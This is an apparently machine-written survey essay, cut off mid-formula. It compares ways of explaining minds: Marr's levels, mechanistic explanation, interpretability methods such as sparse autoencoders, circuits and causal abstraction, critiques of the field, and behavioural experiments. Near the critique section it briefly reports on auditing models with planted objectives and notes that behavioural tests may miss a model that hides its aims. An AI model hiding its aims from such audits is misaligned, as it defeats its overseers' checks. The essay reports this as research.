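# Ways of understanding minds beyond neural-network interpretability

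## What it means to understand a mind

Cognitive science, the study of how minds work in people, other animals and machines, has always used several methods. Some researchers infer hidden processes from behaviour in experiments. Others work out what problem a mind has to solve and what a good solution would look like, or prove theorems about what any capable agent must contain. Still others model the brain, simulate a nervous system from a map of its connections, or write cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are programs with fixed memories and timings. Each of these approaches is a research programme, meaning a family of studies that share a method and an idea of what a good explanation is.

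The programmes were developed to study human and animal minds, which nobody designed. They are now also used to study systems that computer scientists have built but cannot explain. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares the position of these computer scientists with that of cognitive scientists, who have been trying to explain minds for about seventy years.

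### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a large calculation divided among many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A unit that receives 2 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −1 has a sum of −2, and under a common rule that replaces negative sums with zero, its activation is 0. Activations feed into further units until the last ones give the output, such as a probability for each word that could come next in a text. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units, the training data and a training objective, which is a score for how good the outputs are. For a language model, the main objective is to predict the next word or part of a word. A program then sets the weights by repeatedly nudging them in whatever direction improves the score. An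 engineer can read any of the billions of weights that result, but their values don't show how they jointly produce a right answer or a mistake.

Neural-network interpretability is the attempt to make neural networks understandable to people. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a trained network by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. Some researchers look beyond interpretability because many leading companies keep their models' weights private, which leaves outsiders only behaviour to study, and because the obvious parts of a network often have no clear function, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

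### Marr's three levels

In the 1970s David Marr, a neuroscientist who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, met a similar difficulty with the brain. Neurophysiologists could record from single neurons, and psychologists could measure perception very precisely. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, complained that both groups described the behaviour of cells or subjects without explaining it. His own theory of the cerebellum had also disappointed him because, even if it was right, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, proposed four "nearly independent levels of description", which Marr later reduced to three. These levels of analysis describe what problem an information-processing system solves,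 what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

Marr used a cash register as an example. The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. It adds prices because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where they started. These rules do not single out addition, as Marr thought they did, because arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock also obeys all four. A complete account would need a further rule to exclude it. But the task still constrains the operation, and one can work out the constraints without opening the machine.

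The algorithmic level concerns the representations that the machine uses and the steps it applies to them. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that reason. The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten, binary makes it easy to spot a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which can also vary, since transistors can carry out the same procedure as a child with a pencil.

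Philosophers call this freedom multiple realisability. Marr concluded that the levels are "only loosely related", so a researcher has to match each question to the right level. After-images, which people see after staring at a bright light, are explained mainly by biophysics. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and few people would be satisfied by an explanation that described the neurons involved but left out the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could depict. Marr thought the computational level was the most neglected, and also the most important because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware.

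The scheme also applies to artificial systems, though less neatly. For Ku and colleagues, the computational level of a language model begins with the training objective, which is known because people wrote it down, and the network's units and weights belong to the implementation level. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on levels of analysis reports that Hamrick and Mohamed instead place the network's architecture at the algorithmic level and treat the software and graphics chips as the implementation. Neither assignment is wrong, because implementation is whatever sits one step below the procedure being studied, and in a neural network that procedure is hard to separate from what carries it out.

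### Mechanisms

Marr gave researchers a list of questions, and philosophers of science such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel have concentrated on what a good answer contains. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, observed that life scientists frequently explain something by presenting a model of the mechanism responsible, often with a diagram or a simulation, rather than by deriving it from a law of nature, as an older view of explanation required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives three commonly cited definitions of a mechanism. They differ in detail, but in all three a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce the behaviour in question.

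A nerve impulse has all of these ingredients. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, describe the parts as channels in the cell's membrane that let sodium or potassium through. When the channels open, charged particles flow in or out and change the voltage across the membrane. The parts are organised partly by timing. Sodium channels open faster than potassium channels, so the voltage rises before it falls. A heap has no such organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on mechanistic explanation contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is just the sum of its grains' masses and whose grains are interchangeable, with a mantle clock, whose parts depend on their positions and timing.

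Deciding what counts as a part is often harder than in the clock example. Craver's test requires that disrupting the part changes the whole and that engaging the whole changes the part. If damage to a brain region impairs remembering, and a memory task alters activity in that region, the region is probably a component of the memory mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the test is incoherent, because nobody can intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. Mechanisms also nest, so a neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a circuit but a whole mechanism in an account of ion channels. Williams and colleagues stress that neither description is more mechanistic than the other.

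van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, joins this philosophy to Marr's levels. The computational level states what needs explaining; the algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out are together the mechanism, and neither is enough alone. That is a demanding standard. Suppose neuroscientists find four brain regions whose activity goes with the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of speech. They stimulate each region and find that they directly impair only its own function. They then time the flow of activity from one region to the next. On van Bree's account they have located the mechanism in space and time, but they do not yet have it, because they cannot say how the cells in any of those regions interact to do the work.

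### Describing, predicting, explaining and changing

Researchers often fail to distinguish four achievements, some of which can be reached without the others. One is description, which means stating what a system regularly does. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, describes how a heated gas expands but doesn't explain why.

Prediction is a more demanding test of understanding, but a prediction can be right for the wrong reasons. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. van Bree's example is a speedometer's pointer, which tracks a car's speed very accurately but plays no part in moving the car. A more serious case is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. Their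 equations summarised their data and predicted properties of the impulse, but they acknowledged that the equations had no physical basis. Philosophers still disagree about how much the model explains.

Mechanists hold that explaining a behaviour means showing what produces it. A feeling of insight is a poor guide to whether someone understands a system, so van Bree, following Craver and the philosopher James Woodward, tests understanding by asking whether the person can say what the system would have done if its parts or their arrangement had been different.

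Changing a system is a fourth achievement, and it can come before the others. An intervention, in the technical sense, is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. A neuroscientist can disrupt speech with a magnetic pulse while knowing little about how the affected cells contribute to it, and engineers alter a network's behaviour every time they retrain it. Ethical or technical limits may also rule out an intervention that an explanation would otherwise support. In that case, van Bree would test the explanation by its predictions, provided they rest only on the parts the explanation names.

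An error by CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text, shows why understanding a model matters in practice. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. Highlighting the influential part of the image would have pointed to the label, but not explained why it outweighed the fruit. The researchers found units inside CLIP that responded both to pictures and to written words, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

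### Whether the programmes compete

On Marr's view, a psychologist and a neuroscientist who give different accounts of the same ability may be answering separate questions, so their accounts do not necessarily conflict. For example, in his work on depth perception, he and Poggio proposed a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes. When experiments on human vision counted against this first procedure, they replaced it but kept their theory of the problem.

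Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, allow psychology less independence. Psychologists often give a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones, as when they divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Piccinini and Craver call such an analysis a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in some missing structure. In his online summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms. If so, a discovery about the brain can refute a psychological model. For example, a model with a storage component would be wrong if nothing in the brain did the storing, either in one place or across many.

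Daniel Weiskopf disagrees. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, he argues that some cognitive models are not mechanistic but still meet the standards for good explanations. In *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, he adds that psychological and neuroscientific models rely on different basic concepts, experiments and tests, so we should not expect them to fit together. In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure does not make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. But she notes that functional analysis also refers to the structure of a task, and may be distinct if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them.

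Other candidates for non-mechanistic explanation come from network science. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, neurons form tight clusters with a few long-range links between them, and some researchers explain the efficient spread of signals by that pattern alone. According to Khalifa and colleagues, a mechanist can either deny that this is an explanation or treat it as an incomplete mechanistic one. Since a mechanist could give one of these replies to any example, it is hard to say what would count against the mechanists' view.

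In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) turn from what an explanation is to what the evidence can settle. They describe simulations in which Cooper, Yule and Fox compared three kinds of model with people who were learning to diagnose imaginary patients. The learners could ask about symptoms one at a time before naming a disease, and they gradually learned from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. One model updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. Another strengthened and weakened associations, and the third tested explicit hypotheses. All three reproduced the main features of people's behaviour once the researchers added suitable assumptions. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities and a preference for confirming evidence, the associative model needed strongly negative starting associations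 and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a memory that faded.

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation equally well. The result covers one task and a limited set of measurements, so other tests might still distinguish the models, for instance by measuring response times. But a purely computational account does not predict response times, and Cooper and Peebles take this as a reason to specify the procedure as well.

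Cooper and Peebles find that starting from the brain is no more reliable. A brain region that becomes active during a task may serve several functions, and one function may draw on several regions, so inferring a mental process from brain activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is unreliable. Yarkoni and colleagues tried to improve it by training a program on a large collection of published brain-imaging studies. The program could tell studies of attention from studies of executive function, the control of one's own thoughts and actions, with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even perfect accuracy would have shown only where a process happens, not how the neurons carry it out. Cooper and Peebles therefore recommend using cognitive architectures to connect mental processes to the brain, since an architecture specifies procedures that researchers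 can check against both behaviour and brain data.

Much of this dispute arises because the writers address different questions. Marr was concerned with where to begin, Piccinini and Craver with what a finished explanation includes, and Cooper and Peebles with what evidence can decide between rival accounts. A researcher could accept all three positions by starting from the problem, expecting to connect the account to physical parts eventually, and distrusting it until data from another level have narrowed the options. The remaining disagreement is that Weiskopf, unlike Piccinini and Craver, would count some accounts as complete explanations even if nobody ever filled in their physical details.

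The same issue arises in mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns in a network's activations, yield more or fewer patterns depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Many researchers treat this as a defect because they assume a network has one true set of parts. Williams and colleagues question this assumption and would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

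### Four questions for every programme

Each programme tends to do well by its own standards, so a comparison needs questions that apply to all of them.

1. Does the account predict behaviour in new conditions? Fitting data already in hand is weak evidence, as the three models of diagnosis show.

2. Can a researcher use it to work out what an intervention will do? Bending a speedometer's pointer leaves the car's speed unchanged, and an account built on pointers will fail here however well it predicts.

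3. Does it carry over to other systems? Cooper and Peebles imagine a complete record of how signals pass from the senses to the muscles during a simple reaction task. They would still call it incomplete if it held only for one individual's neurons.

4. Has anyone tested the method against ground truth, meaning an account of how a system works that researchers already know to be right? Computer memory offers one: engineers know how it finds an address, how it reads or changes the symbol there, and how transistors hold that symbol. Neuroscientists have tried their own methods on a microprocessor for this reason. A method that has only ever run on brains may give plausible answers that nobody is in a position to correct.

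Explaining what a mind does leaves open whether it has experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about conscious AI to how people choose which level of description matters.

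## Mechanistic analysis of neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can record every unit of a neural network on any input, repeat a run exactly, and change any number inside the network to see what happens. Nobody studying a brain has ever had this much access. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists having the same access to brains, and cite many authors who thought good explanations of thought would still be far off.

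*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), traces the programme's roots to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton discussed how a network can spread one concept over many units. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting units one by one found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Others trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as sentence length from a layer's activations. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made the more ambitious proposal that a network consists of meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Most current work tries to recover those features and connections.

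### From activations to features

Much of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptrons, which are layers of ordinary units, then process each position separately. To study a layer, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the layer's activations for each token.

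Single activations are hard to interpret because many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of activations. In a layer with two units, for example, text about dogs might set them to 1 and 0, French text to 0 and 1, and sarcasm to 0.6 and 0.8. Someone looking only at the first unit would confuse dogs with sarcasm, and switching that unit off would interfere with both.

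A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates such mixtures. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as reconstructing a model's activations through a much wider layer in which few units are active at once. In its standard form, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where x is the list of recorded activations, f is the list of feature strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

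loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets the balance between them, and usually fixes the length of each feature's output weights. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.

In the two-unit example, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations 0.6 and 0.8 perfectly with either the sarcasm feature at strength 1, or the dogs feature at 0.6 and the French feature at 0.8. The penalty is λ in the first case and 1.4λ in the second, so training favours the sarcasm feature. But a French text about dogs could have produced the same activations, so the method relies on the assumption that few features are present at once.

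Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. By mid-2024 they had extracted features from models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list recurring faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that separately trained autoencoders may produce different individual features that together occupy the same broader set of directions.

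### Finding and checking a circuit

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that produce a particular behaviour. The parts may be units, attention heads or features from a sparse autoencoder. To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour with a clear right answer, measure how much each part affects it, and study the weights between the parts that matter. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes an automated version by Conmy and colleagues, which tests components by removing them one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output.

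Setting an activation to zero is the simplest way to remove part of a network, but zero is an arbitrary value that may put the rest of the network in an unusual state. Activation replacement, or activation patching, instead uses a value from another input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". To test whether some part of the network records whether the giver was named first or second, a researcher can run the network on another sentence in which the giver is named first, copy that part's activations into the original run, and let the run continue. If the part does record this, the answer should change to "Kristi".

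Causal abstraction turns this kind of check into a definition. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, pairs its steps with parts of the network, and requires interventions on the steps and on the corresponding parts to have matching results. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two answers agree.

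In the matching network, one hidden unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units have the same activation only when the inputs are equal, so together they represent the answer to the first check. With four zeros as input, both pairs are equal and the two answers agree. If we replace the activations of those two units with the ones they have when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the algorithm predicts that the answers will now disagree, and the network's output should change accordingly. Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

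τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's final state into the algorithm's. This condition does not settle where the network represents each step, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of units for each step.

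### Addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known complete analysis. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

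Nanda and colleagues found that the network performs addition by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts the first number, a, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, so the 113 possible inputs lie around a circle like the hours on a clock.
2. The attention heads and the multi-layer perceptron add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
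3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) from those two values. This has its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network repeats this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

One value of k would not separate the answers well, because some wrong answer always scores about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. Using five values helps because different wrong answers score close to 1 for each value. For 100 + 20, if all five counted equally, the correct answer 7 would score 5 and its neighbour 8 would score about −2.

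A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, gave the researchers clear features without the need for a sparse autoencoder. The embeddings contained only six significant frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 units in the multi-layer perceptron, 433 closely followed a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency. Replacing those units' activations with the formula raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. When the researchers blocked the ten directions through which the units send these waves to the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

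Nanda and colleagues also used the analysis to explain the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. They followed the circuit through training by measuring how well the network did with only the key frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised examples for the first 1,400 passes and built the circuit over the next 8,000, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. That accuracy jumped when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

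### A different algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how far this explanation applies to similar networks. Using remainders after division by 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention could not vary with the input. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The standard network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other used a procedure they call the Pizza.

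The Pizza averages the two embeddings instead of adding their angles, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 once we subtract multiples of 12. Their midpoints all lie on the line that runs through 2 and 8. The network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, and for this it needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication. The approximate score for an answer c is

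|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor falls towards zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For instance, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

If the network uses the Pizza algorithm, its confidence should depend on the difference between the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues found that it did. When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock. The network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three, because the circles failed on different pairs of inputs. The standard network got every sum right with three circles.

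As Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention could depend on the input, networks moved from one algorithm to the other. Some appeared to combine the two, and many used neither. By the researchers' strict criterion, only about 34 per cent of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Similar structure can also appear in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in an image-generating model that had learned the task from pictures.

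The Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms for addition, can both give perfect answers, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Examining the networks' internals did. This is an advantage over the case Cooper and Peebles described, in which three models of medical diagnosis all fitted people's behaviour. But knowing how one network adds is a poor guide to how another does, even when the two are nearly alike.

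### Whether an explanation is the right one

Internal evidence can also fit several explanations of the same network. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match one network under causal abstraction. A related problem is that different ways of doing the analysis can give different circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one widely used method also finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Some of these differences are harmless, since one account may just be more detailed than another. But if two accounts predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and researchers can test them by doing the experiment.

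Finding the best circuit may also take too long. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to check. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many natural versions of the search are NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every case in a time that grows reasonably with network size. One example is finding a circuit below a given size that, on its own, reproduces the network's output on a single input. This problem remains hard in shallower networks, and even approximating the smallest such circuit is hard. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still, which may be why some circuits look faithful on the test data but fail on other inputs.

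Adolfi and colleagues showed that a less demanding search is feasible, because one can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit it cannot do without. One way is to remove units one by one until the behaviour breaks. The circuit just before the break is sufficient, and the last unit removed was essential to it, although other units may be superfluous. When Conmy and colleagues' automated method succeeds, it is probably because it finds circuits of this kind. The hardness results concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

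Sutter and colleagues raise a more basic objection to causal abstraction. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers usually transform the activations before choosing which part to replace. Most use a linear transformation, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if any reversible transformation is allowed. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough transformation can in effect memorise the inputs and rearrange the activations to suit the algorithm.

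Their experiments went beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task. Using flexible transformations, they matched an algorithm for the Juana and Kristi task to untrained language models with 100 per cent accuracy, even though those models cannot do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The linear restriction is therefore useful, but some networks appear to encode information in ways that linear methods miss, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Linear transformations can also mislead: *Parasite Features* (2026) describes one through which the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

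Geiger and colleagues suggest that the best way to study which transformations to allow is to test how well the resulting explanation predicts and generalises. This is sensible, but the test has to be demanding, since Sutter and colleagues' transformations also succeeded on examples held back from training. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is a useful control. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the match provides little evidence about what training produced.

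Most of these studies also concern a single output, such as one number or one name. A language model writing an essay or carrying out a long task produces thousands of tokens and takes each one back in as input. Changing an activation early on may change a word, and the original and altered runs are then hard to compare position by position because their text differs. Part of the process also takes place in the text, when the model uses a conclusion it has already written down. A circuit for each token would not necessarily explain why the whole answer developed as it did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism of a computation that unfolds over time may be better described as a path through the network's possible states than as a fixed set of parts.

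### The case against the programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare AI models to weather systems, which meteorologists do not explain molecule by molecule. Because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been much simpler. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

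Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the programme's poor record. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A team at Google DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, but the parts they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns.

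Some of this evidence does not count against mechanistic work. Barez and colleagues treat saliency maps as a separate family of methods, and their survey covers representation engineering as well as circuits, so part of the disagreement is about which level to study. The addition network shows that a short, accurate explanation is sometimes possible, but it also supports the point about simplicity, because a few lines of code could replace it. Researchers have since traced how a large language model adds 36 and 59, and have used interpretability tools to audit models with planted objectives. These results weaken the claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but they do not show that anyone can explain a whole language model, and Barez and colleagues do not claim that anyone can. They argue that behavioural tests may miss a model that hides its aims, but say it is unclear whether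 current mechanistic methods can catch such failures.

Their survey divides the field into six research orientations. Ambitious interpretability, the main target of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, aims for a complete mechanistic understanding. Pragmatic interpretability looks for interventions that improve performance on measurable safety tasks, so a pragmatic researcher could accept much of the criticism and continue their work. Developmental interpretability studies how models learn, as Nanda and colleagues did, and interpretability across time looks for the causes of a model's behaviour. In introspective interpretability, models report on themselves, and automated interpretability uses software to do more of the discovery.

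### From finding a part to inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that the field's tools for finding things inside networks are better than its rules for deciding what those findings prove. They compare it with neuroscience, where researchers learned to separate several questions that at first looked like one.

A system may contain information that it does not use. Neuroscientists can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Likewise, a probe may recover a grammatical property from a language model that does not use it. To test whether a system uses the information, researchers have to remove or change the information and see whether later steps change as expected.

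Even when an intervention changes behaviour, it may not reveal what the part does. If researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The brief silencing had disrupted other regions downstream. The opposite can happen in language models. When researchers disable an attention head, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the head look less important than it was. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is thought to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. Nanda and colleagues came close to this standard by giving a formula for most units and checking what happened when they replaced the units with the formula.

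We can know what each part of a network does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the front of both halves of its brain are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time for the movement. Together, these results showed that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have established this.

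Hu and colleagues also recommend that researchers reconsider whether they chose the right kind of part. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm stays largely the same during training while the attention heads that implement it change, so a description of the algorithm would remain accurate after a list of heads had gone out of date. They are equally cautious about using networks to learn about the outside world. A network can reach the right answers by a computation unlike the one that produced its training data, so a mechanism found inside it is only a hypothesis about anything else, and testing it requires separate evidence, such as experiments on behaviour.

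## Inferring inner processes from behaviour and self-report

Psychologists can rarely see inside the minds they study, so they change a task and observe how the answers change. The same approach works on a language model whose weights are private. Researchers can also fit a model to a large record of choices, or ask the subject to explain what it did.

### Response times and errors

In a typical experiment, researchers vary one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then showed them another digit and asked whether it had been in the list. Each extra digit in the list delayed the answer by about 38 milliseconds. Sternberg inferred that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time. The delay per digit was about the same for "yes" and "no" answers, which suggested that people go through the whole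 list even after finding a match. But James Townsend later showed that comparing all the digits at once would produce the same delays if each comparison slowed as the list grew.

Response times can also indicate how memory is organised. Ku and colleagues cite a classic finding that people agree faster that a canary can sing than that a canary can fly. One explanation is that memory links concepts in a network, with singing linked directly to canaries but flying linked to birds. Judging that a canary can fly would then take an extra step.

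Language models have no response time of this kind, because their speed depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the answer. Researchers therefore need a linking hypothesis, which is a rule matching some property of the model to a human measure. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common ones. One links reading time to surprisal, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to a word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, so people should take longer to read the second. Surprisal has predicted several effects in how people process sentences, but larger models do not always predict reading times better.

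Other linking hypotheses use the distance between a model's internal representations, its answers when given the same instructions as people, or the number of tokens it writes before answering. A match under one hypothesis may not hold under another. Shah and colleagues want researchers to state which hypothesis they are using and to compare several models, since a match in a single model shows only that a match is possible.

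### How vision-language models confuse objects

Errors can be as informative as response times. A system that uses the same internal features to process several objects at once may register red, blue, square and circle without keeping track of which colour goes with which shape. People sometimes make this mistake: after seeing a red square and a blue circle, they remember a red circle. If this explanation is right, such mistakes should be more common when the objects share more features.

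Ku and colleagues describe tests of this prediction on vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. In 2024 Campbell and colleagues found that such models were very accurate when the target stood out by a single feature, like a red shape among green ones. When only a combination of features set the target apart, like a red circle among red squares and green circles, accuracy fell as the number of other objects rose. When describing scenes, the models attached features to the wrong objects more often if the scene offered more chances for a mix-up. In related work, models judged the number of objects accurately in small groups but badly in larger ones, as people do when they see a picture too briefly to count.

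This is better evidence than a low overall score, because the theory had predicted which pictures would be hard. It suggests that the models process objects in parallel using shared features. But it does not show whether the features get mixed up in the image encoder or in the language model that receives its output. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the network.

### Turning similarity judgements into a map

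Psychologists also ask people how similar two things are and use the answers to work out how the mind arranges a whole set of them. The usual technique, multidimensional scaling, places each item on a map so that similar items are close together. It has four steps:

1. Collect a similarity rating for every pair of items.
2. Convert the ratings into dissimilarities, δᵢⱼ, where i and j stand for two items.
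3. Choose a number of dimensions and place the items at random.
4. Move them until the distances on the map, dᵢⱼ, match the dissimilarities as closely as possible.

A common measure of the mismatch is

stress = √(Σ(dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²),

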